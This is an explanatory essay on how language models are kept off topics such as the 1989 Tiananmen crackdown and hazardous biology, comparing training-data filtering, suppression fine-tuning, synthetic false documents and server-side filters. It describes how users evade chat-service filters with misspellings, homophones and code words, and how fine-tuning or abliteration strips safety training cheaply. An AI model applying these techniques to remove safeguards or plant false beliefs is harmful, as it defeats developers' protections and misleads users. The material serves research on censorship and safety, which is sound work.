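# Censoring and filtering topics inside language models: cost, reliability and the risk of false beliefs

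## Where a topic can be blocked in an AI system

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen run on language models, which are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time. Companies sometimes want their models to avoid a topic because it is dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, or because a government forbids it. They can add a filter that checks what goes into and comes out of the model, or they can change the model itself through training. Researchers have learned about changing the model mostly from experiments on removing hazardous knowledge and from studies of political censorship in Chinese models.

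Suppose a user asks a chat service, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" In June of that year the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the subject has long been taboo in China. A filter on the company's server may detect a forbidden term and return an error before the model runs. If the question passes, the service may search the web, and a filter can end the exchange before or after the results arrive. The model's training may lead it to refuse or to recite an official account. If it starts to describe the killings, another filter can catch the answer as it streams out and erase it from the screen. The model may also lack the information to answer because its developer left the subject out of its training data.

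### How training puts a topic into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights. Whatever a model has learned about the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 is stored in its weights, which contain no separate entry on the topic that someone could delete.

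Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer gathers and cleans an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts each next token in this text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After a bad prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. A model trained on many accounts of the crackdown therefore learns to complete a sentence about it correctly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions.

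Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who wants the model to refuse can include refusals among the examples or give them high scores. "Fine-tuning" also covers any further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Outsiders can do this too if they have the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

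Last, the developer builds the model into a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters on inputs and outputs are part of the system.

### Four ways to keep a model off a topic

The stage at which a developer intervenes largely decides who can undo the intervention later.

| Intervention | What changes in the weights | Who can reverse it | Does it survive a download? |
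|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: leaving text on the topic out of pretraining | They never take in the topic, apart from what slips through | Anyone with the weights, by training on the missing text | Yes |
| Suppression: training the model to withhold or recast what it has learned | The way the model answers; most of the facts seem to stay | Anyone with the weights, often cheaply; sometimes customers of a closed model | Yes, until someone removes it |
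| False replacement text: training on documents that tell a different story | They take in the false account, on top of the true one or in place of it | Anyone with the weights, by training on true text; how easily is less clear | Yes |
| External filter: checking prompts, searches and answers outside the model | Nothing | Whoever runs the service; users can also word their way past it | No |

In the best-known trial of data filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from a training set and trained models from scratch on the rest. They filtered with a list of keywords, backed in some versions by a classifier (a smaller model that labels each document as on or off the topic). An attacker with the weights can still teach such a model what it missed, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, whereas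 existing post-training safeguards fail within several hundred steps or fewer. However, the filtered models could use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A model that had never read about 1989 could presumably use an encyclopedia article fetched by a search tool in the same way, so a censor who filtered the training data would still have to check the search results.

It is also unclear how far the biology result applies to politics. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues consider it "effectively impossible" to exclude all objectionable content from training data on this scale (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). A keyword list can catch the technical vocabulary of hazardous biology, but the Tiananmen crackdown comes up in memoirs, jokes and news reports on other subjects, and Chinese internet users write "May 35th" for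 4 June to evade censors.

Suppression is easier to find in models that people use. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose censorship persists even when people run it privately, without the company's servers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three comparison models did not treat as harmful. R1 normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it left the reasoning empty and gave either a flat refusal or a stock statement favourable to China. A request to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square got an apology and no answer. A question about the background of Taiwan's independence movement got a paragraph on Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. R1 gave stock statements in response to 97.3% of the prompts and refused the other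 2.7%. Because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered the censorship, these figures don't measure how often it occurs. Answering with an approved account is called narrative steering, and a reader who does not know the subject will have more trouble noticing it than a refusal.

People who have a model's weights can remove its topic suppression. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, reports that a company called Interpretic AI released a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with the censorship removed. According to the article's Chinese edition, *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), the original censored 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and the edited version censored 4. The company produced these counts itself, using an unnamed language model as the judge. Keeping the weights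 private makes removal harder but does not always prevent it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers.

False replacement text is meant to change what the model treats as fact, whereas a stock answer only changes its reply to a question. A developer could generate thousands of invented news reports, textbook pages and diary entries in which the spring of 1989 passes quietly in Beijing, and train the model on them as if they were ordinary documents. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tried training on synthetic documents at scale as an additional defence and reported negative results.

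### External filters in five Chinese chat services

Chinese rules hold AI providers responsible for what their services generate, and training alone does not give providers the certainty they need. In an appendix, Ablove and colleagues describe refusals that came from the models themselves. None of these refusals was consistent, and a question that drew one did so in three out of five runs on average. When asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen called it a normal rotation of officials in one run and gave the reported reasons, including an alleged affair, in the other four. The researchers present these cases as anecdotes, but the cases fit the study's main finding that all five services add conventional blocking on top of the model.

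The services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from ByteDance), Kimi (from Moonshot AI) and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese censorship, the researchers drew up 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program typed each of the 240 into each service five times, at human typing speed and in a new chat each time. The researchers also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what the screen showed. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

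Blocks on the question itself were almost completely consistent. The input filters at DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao always blocked the Chinese-language questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the meaning of "May 35th". Baidu-Chat almost always began a search first, and sometimes stopped before any results came back. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked exchanges after the search had finished. In one test, the researchers asked Kimi about "knat nam" and told it to reverse the letters. Kimi searched for Tank Man, the lone protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, and the service then blocked the exchange.

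Blocks on the answer were much less consistent. Of 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once in five runs, only 29 were blocked every time. An output filter reacts to what the model writes, which differs from run to run, and it also catches harmless text. For the question "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent the browser a correct answer, which includes the name Xi Jinping, but the user saw a content security warning.

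That answer had already reached the user's machine, and all five services sent partial or complete answers before blocking them. At DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average close to full length, and Baidu-Chat sent the whole text but displayed only a fragment. When the block came after a search, the links had already reached the user's device. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question. Some of the links led to sites that China's national firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Most users will never inspect their network traffic, but some of these answers also appeared briefly on screen.

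Determined users can get past both input and output filters. The researchers used misspellings, Chinese homophones and instructions to reply in code words, and received a relevant answer to every blocked question. This suggests that the models behind the filters still held a good deal of information on the blocked topics.

The services have changed since March 2025, but filters of this type remain in use. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) records error messages from Qwen3 Max on sensitive prompts about Taiwan, which suggest that a filter stops the question before it reaches the model. *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a small test that AIthropology Lab ran on a single night in November 2026. The lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them, but then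 a one-line refusal replaced the whole text.

### Why a filter does not protect a downloaded model

An external filter is a separate program on the company's server, so it doesn't affect someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home. If the developer ships a filter with the weights, the user can leave it out. Researchers have long used this difference between hosted and downloaded models to study Chinese models. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put the same political questions to models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share weights, and to their official Chinese versions. The answers were more substantive where the censorship was looser.

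A developer who wants a restriction to hold in other people's copies has to put it into the weights before release. Moonshot did something similar in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is probably still there. Moonshot cannot reverse its decision in copies already in circulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards in them as relatively easy to remove.

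### Ignorance, silence and false belief

A model can answer the Tiananmen question poorly for different reasons. It is ignorant if its weights do not hold the facts, and silent if they do but its training steers the answer elsewhere. It has a false belief if it treats a wrong account as true. "Belief" here implies nothing about consciousness. It covers three signs, which are that the model asserts the claim, relies on it in other tasks, and represents it internally as true. These signs can conflict. A model might deny the killings when asked directly but mention the army's attack on the protesters in an essay on why the party leader Zhao Ziyang fell from power that summer.

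A model's answer alone often does not show whether the model lacks information or is withholding it. The summary line of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) states that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". That describes Qwen's output, and a model that knows the story and withholds it could write the same thing. Ignorance can also be mistaken for refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted as refusals some responses from models that did not know the person. A model that lacks the information may also confabulate, or fill the gap with a fluent invention, and so state something false that nobody trained it to state.

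Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily correct what it writes, either. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) examines "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that members of the public have altered to stop them refusing. The altered models no longer refused, but they kept a bias about Taiwan that varies with the Chinese script used in the question.

Whether a developer or a government should change a model's weights to keep it off a topic depends on how much computing the change takes and what abilities the model loses. It also depends on whether the knowledge stays out of the model, how much further training would bring it back, and whether a model trained to avoid a subject also produces false statements or forms false beliefs.

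## The view that censoring the model itself costs too much and corrupts it

Critics of changing a model's weights can object that the work is expensive, that it damages the model's other knowledge, or that later training undoes it. No single author holds the whole view. Its parts come from political scientists who study Chinese censorship, commentators on China's AI industry and researchers who study fine-tuning. In its strongest form, the combined argument has three premises:

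1. The cost premise: text about a topic lies scattered through hundreds of millions of documents, many of them mainly about something else. Finding it, and training a new model on the rest, is therefore expensive.
2. The dependence premise: facts explain and support one another. Removing or falsifying one therefore puts pressure on many others.
3. The wrapper premise: training a finished model to avoid a topic hides the model's knowledge and leaves it largely intact. More training therefore brings it back.

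The cost premise counts only against data filtering. The dependence premise counts against data filtering and false replacement text, because both aim to leave the model without a true account of the topic, which would also make it unreliable on neighbouring subjects. The wrapper premise counts against suppression, because suppression will not last once outsiders can train the model. If all three premises hold, every way of changing the weights has a serious defect, and a censor has to rely on external filters.

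Parts of the argument would hold even if one of its premises were false. If filtering were cheap, the filtered model would still be unreliable on topics close to the ones removed. If facts were easy to separate, filtering would be expensive but would not damage the model's other knowledge, and a rich government might pay for it. The argument is most vulnerable on the wrapper premise. Suppression needs much less computing than training a new model, so if it also lasted, a censor would have an affordable method and the general conclusion would fail. Even if the premise is true, it matters little for a model that outsiders cannot train.

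The dependence and wrapper premises are also in tension. If suppression leaves a model's knowledge of the Tiananmen crackdown intact, the facts that depend on the crackdown are still supported, and there is no gap to corrupt anything. The objections about high cost, corruption and fragility therefore apply to different methods, and no method is clearly open to all three.

### The cost of finding a topic, and the "stability tax"

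Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare techniques that a censor could borrow from AI safety research. They rate the computing required for data filtering as "very high" and for post-training as moderate to high. Much of the difference arises because filtering an existing model's data means retraining it from scratch. A company already about to train a new model would need extra computing only for the filter.

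Ball and Hackemann also think that the difficulty depends on the topic. Keyword lists and blocked websites can remove a specific fact or historical event, but removing a viewpoint takes more skill and a trained classifier. By that standard, the Tiananmen crackdown is much easier to remove than criticism of one-party rule. They do not expect the expense to deter censors, and cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies start by filtering out "problematic" information and building a set of banned keywords. They also fear that progress in alignment research will give censors better tools.

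Censorship may also make a company lose customers. A 2026 East Asia Forum article calls this kind of loss a "stability tax", which the Chinese government's commitment to political control imposes on the country's AI ambitions. According to IANS's summary, *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), the value of generative AI lies in open-ended language, which is exactly what the government wants to control. Electric cars and batteries, in which China excels, raise no such conflict. The article notes that DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on politically sensitive topics. It also cites a comparison on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in which Chinese models refused more often than foreign ones and gave shorter and less accurate answers.

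The commercial evidence is weaker. Downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, but the second period is half as long, and the first includes the burst of publicity after R1's launch. Australia, Taiwan and Italy bar DeepSeek from government systems, but Australia and Taiwan cited data security.

Poor answers about Chinese politics do not show that a model is worse at anything else, either. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship, whether censorship lowers the quality of Chinese models. Both replied that the models do very well in many areas. Pan did give an example of censorship disrupting an unrelated task, in which DeepSeek deleted a whole chat about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall because Mao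 Zedong had come up. Pan attributes such deletions to the application, so they would continue even if the developer left the weights alone. South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown* adds that pessimists underestimate models built for industry, where politics seldom comes up.

### Facts that depend on the 1989 crackdown

Knowing about the crackdown helps a model predict text on many subjects. Chang (2024), in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, notes that models are trained without being given each document's field, so that "all fields are combined in one unified space". Chang values this because it lets a model connect ideas across disciplines. The same mixing gives a censor reason to fear that a gap in one subject will affect others.

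Four later events show what is at stake. Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party's general secretary, opposed martial law in the spring of 1989, lost his post that June and lived under house arrest until his death in 2005. The United States and the European Community stopped arms sales to China that same June and kept their embargoes for decades. Liu Xiaobo, a writer who joined a hunger strike in the square and helped to negotiate the students' retreat, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. Crowds in Hong Kong held a candlelight vigil for the dead every 4 June from 1990 to 2019.

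| Later event | If the crackdown is missing from the model | If the model has to deny the crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's fall | The party's leader loses office for no visible reason. The model must admit ignorance or guess, and the high inflation of 1988 is a tempting wrong guess. | It needs some other offence that would explain more than fifteen years of house arrest. |
| The arms embargoes | Western governments act together in one month without a cause. The model may guess at a dispute over Taiwan. | It must describe the embargoes as punishment for something that did not happen, or invent another reason. |
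| Liu's Nobel Prize | The prize still makes sense, because Liu was serving an eleven-year sentence over a democratic manifesto from 2008. Liu's biography has a hole in 1989. | It must find another reason for Liu's first prison term and reject part of the case for the award. |
| The Hong Kong vigils | Crowds mourn on the same date for thirty years, and the model does not know whom. | It must treat the mourners as deceived or dishonest. |

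The damage from a missing event depends on how widely the developer filters. A filter that removed every document mentioning the crackdown would also remove most accounts of the embargoes and nearly all accounts of the vigils. The model would have fewer unexplained facts but a much larger gap in its knowledge of China. A narrower filter would leave those facts in the training data, and a capable model might infer from a date, a square, an embargo and thirty years of mourning that the army had killed people.

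Denial requires more invention, although a single claim, that Western governments and journalists made up the massacre, would explain the embargoes, the prize and the vigils. That claim would not explain why the party itself removed Zhao for supporting what it called turmoil, so a model trained to deny the events altogether would contradict the party's own record.

Chinese officials usually avoid this problem by defending the crackdown. In 2019 the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, described the protests as political turbulence and the government's response as the correct policy. On that account, Zhao's dismissal, the embargoes and the vigils still follow from what happened in June 1989, and only the judgement of them changes. The dependence premise is therefore stronger against a censor who wants ignorance or denial than against one who is content with narrative steering.

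It also matters whether a model connects its facts, since learning to predict the next token does not require it to reconcile conflicting answers. Cameron Berg, who runs the nonprofit Reciprocal Research, comes nearest to arguing that better models will make such conflicts harder to contain. In a summary of Berg's 2026 *Wall Street Journal* essay, Lukianoff and Thierer write that the better AI systems get, the more they encourage people to test claims and notice contradictions. Point of View quotes Berg's explanation that a model has "absorbed Enlightenment epistemology as a byproduct of learning to model human reasoning". This explanation concerns habits of reasoning and is not evidence about how models store particular facts. Roberts told Truex that people had made similar predictions about social media, which both protesters and governments then learned to use.

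### Eddie Yang on censored data

In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the effect of censorship on AI training data an "authoritarian data problem". Censors delete text, citizens are afraid to write freely, and propaganda fills the gap. Developers in other countries then train on what remains. Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has about 1.3 million entries, while the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million.

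Yang's main experiment concerns AI that governments use for censorship. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. Training a model on more of this censored data barely improved its ability to recognise sensitive posts, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. According to Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when people who have censored themselves for years start to write things that were not in the model's training data.

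This supports the idea that a gap in the training data can weaken a model at a task its owner cares about. But Yang's model labels posts, as an external filter does, so the result doesn't give a reason to prefer external filters to changing the weights. A government that chose filters would still need many examples of forbidden speech to train them, and Yang's experiment suggests that it can get some from abroad. Yang does not argue that filtering a chatbot's training data is too expensive, or that later training would undo its effects.

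### Fine-tuning as a "wrapper"

The wrapper premise takes its name from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argue that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model gained in pretraining. It usually adds a small transformation on top of them, "creating the illusion that they have been modified".

In one experiment, for example, they pretrained a small model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*, so a model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. The "add one" step would be only a wrapper around the old skill, though the model would seem to have swapped one skill for another. When the researchers fine-tuned with small adjustments to the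 weights, deleting just 5 to 15 of the model's units afterward restored much of its ability to count *a*. A simple readout of the model's inner layers could also still recover the number of *a*s.

The researchers then tried something closer to censorship by fine-tuning models that write simple children's stories to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories had twists, the same share as for a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 300 steps of training both models to write twists, the share rose to 69% for the fine-tuned model and 44% for the other, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had kept some of what the other had to learn.

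Jain and colleagues conclude that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a seemingly unrelated purpose. If political suppression works in the same way, a company that adapted a Chinese open-weight model for customer service might unintentionally loosen its censorship. However, the experiments used small models and tested skills such as counting, and fine-tuning may affect knowledge of events in 1989 differently. Larger changes to the weights also sometimes altered the underlying computation. The study covers only ordinary fine-tuning, and Jain and colleagues call for new methods that would delete unsafe abilities more thoroughly.

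People who accept the wrapper thesis can still favour changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote the thesis at the start of their paper on filtering biology data, where it serves as a reason to act before the model learns the topic. Ball and Hackemann agree that further training can remove what post-training adds, though most chatbot users will never retrain the model. They still think post-training can enforce a viewpoint effectively.

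### What would refute each premise

The claim that censoring a model costs too much would be wrong for any topic a developer could remove for a small share of the training budget, with little other loss to the model. This has largely happened for hazardous biology. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used took an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The claim could still be true for politics. Researchers could test this by filtering out the Tiananmen crackdown with a similar share of the computing, then questioning the model about it directly, indirectly and in slang. They would also need to check that the model knew as much about the rest of China in the 1980s as one trained on the full data.

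To test the dependence premise, researchers would need two models trained on the same data except for the text about the crackdown. The premise would fail for missing facts if the filtered model was as accurate as the other about Zhao, the embargoes, Liu and the vigils, and said it did not know when a question required knowledge of the crackdown itself. It would fail for false facts if a model that had learned to deny the killings gave no other wrong answers, even to questions that required combining several facts.

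The wrapper premise would be false if a suppressed model needed as much training to recover a topic as a model that had never read about it would need to learn it. To test this, the researchers should leave some facts out of the retraining text and then ask the model about them. If it can supply details that it could not have read there or guessed, it still had them before the retraining.

Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* reports that even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's model still spread Communist Party disinformation, including claims about Taiwan's history. If those claims come from the pretraining data, removing a filter around the model will not make its answers accurate.

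## The view that removing data before training is a sound safeguard

Some safety researchers agree that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, and conclude that developers should remove dangerous material before training so that the model has no such knowledge to suppress later. The main advocates are EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models; and researchers connected with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They worry about weapons and other serious misuse. Their experiments are about biology and medicine, and they did not test the method for political censorship.

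### The argument from ignorance

Refusal training and external filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker who gets around them can still reach it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that lacked knowledge of bomb-making would be of little use to a bomber, even if it answered every question. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, add that unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, often leaves some of it behind or damages the model's other abilities.

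The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or recall copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names training data selection and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for such models. Filtering training data could also help with closed models. Attackers sometimes get past the filters on a chat service, but a model that still cannot answer after researchers have tampered with its weights probably lacks the ability.

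Leaving a model ignorant of a topic also looks safer than teaching it something false. Filtering adds nothing untrue to the training data, so the model doesn't learn an invented account that conflicts with its other knowledge. But a model can still give false answers about a topic it wasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models and then asked them common health questions. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another fluently but wrongly linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease.

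A developer who wants the model to decline such questions has to train it to do so. Rathi and Radford trained models with 1.8 billion weights to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. When individual medical words had been filtered from a model's training data, the model refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it did not start refusing ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that it learned to tell words it had trained on from words it had not. When whole medical documents had been filtered out instead, the model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. *Deep Ignorance* also removed whole documents, so its models may have the same problem.

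### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, wanted the study partly to answer a claim by AI companies. As Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reports, Biderman was annoyed by the industry's refrain that its datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. The pretraining data for *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, contained about 410 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues searched all of them, in five steps:

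1. **Collect examples.** The team started with 24,453 scientific papers on biology relevant to weapons. The makers of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, had already gathered them.
2. **Make a keyword list.** Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of these papers. It then judged whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in papers on general biology, which left 6,178. They include "filoviruses", "viral assembly" and "gisaid database".
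3. **Search for the keywords.** A program looked for the terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed in this way.
4. **Review the rest.** A classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge. It had learned from 198,184 labelled documents, including papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because dangerous facts do not appear only in journals. The team set the cut-off at about 1%, so the classifier rejected documents on slight suspicion.
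5. **Train new models.** The team trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more science and question answering. Filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total. Since only the data differed, the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

The team's "strong filter" skips the fourth step and discards every document with two or more keywords. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak filter" is identical in pretraining but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both main versions therefore filtered most of the training data by keywords alone.

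In a test that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The team's filters removed, among other documents, a news report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The team chose to remove too much rather than risk missing dangerous text.

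### What the filtered models knew

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to dangerous work, and did not test whether a model could help make a weapon. One question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Using a proxy like this lets researchers publish most of their methods and results safely, but a low score shows only that the model lacks some of the background knowledge.

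Models can also score well on multiple-choice tests by clever guessing. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so random guessing would average 25%, but always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a completion test, in which the model was never shown the options together. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

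| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance on the completion test. On the multiple-choice test, the weakly filtered model still scored half as far above chance as the unfiltered model, and the strongly filtered model scored slightly higher than that. EleutherAI's summary that the scores fell to near chance is therefore accurate only for the completion test. Some of the filtered models' margin above chance on the multiple-choice test may come from guessing strategies that the team did not manage to exclude. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so unfamiliarity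 with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

Filtering caused little loss of general knowledge as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one on the average of MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense. But none of these models was strong. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, scored 58% on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. A more capable model would have more knowledge to lose, and might also be better at working out what was missing.

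Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Their filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of its lead over chance. They saw no significant loss on other tests. They also found that a classifier can do well in a trial and fail in use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, was their best method for recognising hazardous documents written by language models for the trial. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without a filter.

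Rathi and Radford filtered by token to avoid throwing away useful text. In an article about growing vegetables in water, they labelled only the passage on food poisoning. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects. The best version predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both methods worked better on larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

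The approach also works on models that do not write text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins and did not harm their performance on other proteins. These proteins could be selected by whether they came from a virus, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used keywords to estimate which documents were dangerous.

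### Why the advocates limit filtering to technical knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A fact about a virus is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes requires no special information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in its training data.

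The distinction is a hypothesis, but it would explain some conflicting results. Two other teams, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, had removed toxic and harmful text from training data. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini's models themselves. The filtered one resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, but it was much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of a model obeying harmful requests.

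The filtered subject also has to be broad enough. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers more niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it can separate overlapping skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

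The results vary even within biology. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found the filtering ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much text they remove or how they choose it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method failed or OpenAI applied it badly.

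Advocates sometimes claim more than the experiments support. The filtered model's scores rose when the team trained it on the missing papers, though they stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Yet Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

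Kyle O'Brien (2026), the other lead author, has since become more cautious. In an autumn 2026 post, O'Brien writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can train them on the missing text or supply it in a prompt. O'Brien worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. A reader of O'Brien's original summary had raised the related concern that a model with enough chemistry and physics might work out how to build a bomb without having read about one. The 2025 experiments tested recall in fairly weak models, so they cannot rule this out for models that reason well. Other researchers are trying to strengthen the method. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that medical knowledge was harder to restore when it was actively suppressed during pretraining as well as filtered than when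 it was only filtered.

### Giving trusted users the missing knowledge

Vaccine researchers need some of the same biology as weapon makers. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a separate database. When a virologist vetted by the company asked a question, the service would add relevant papers from the database to the prompt. Everyone else would use the same model without the database. This relies on a filtered model being able to use information in its prompt. Withholding the database therefore offers no protection with an open-weight model, because users can supply the papers themselves.

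Rathi and Radford propose two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing text instead of starting from scratch. They expect this to be fairly cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. A complete model would probably handle difficult questions better, because expertise helps in judging and combining sources. However, the developer would then have a dangerous set of weights to protect. If it used a database of papers instead, it could cut off a user's access to them without changing the model.

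### What would carry over to a political topic

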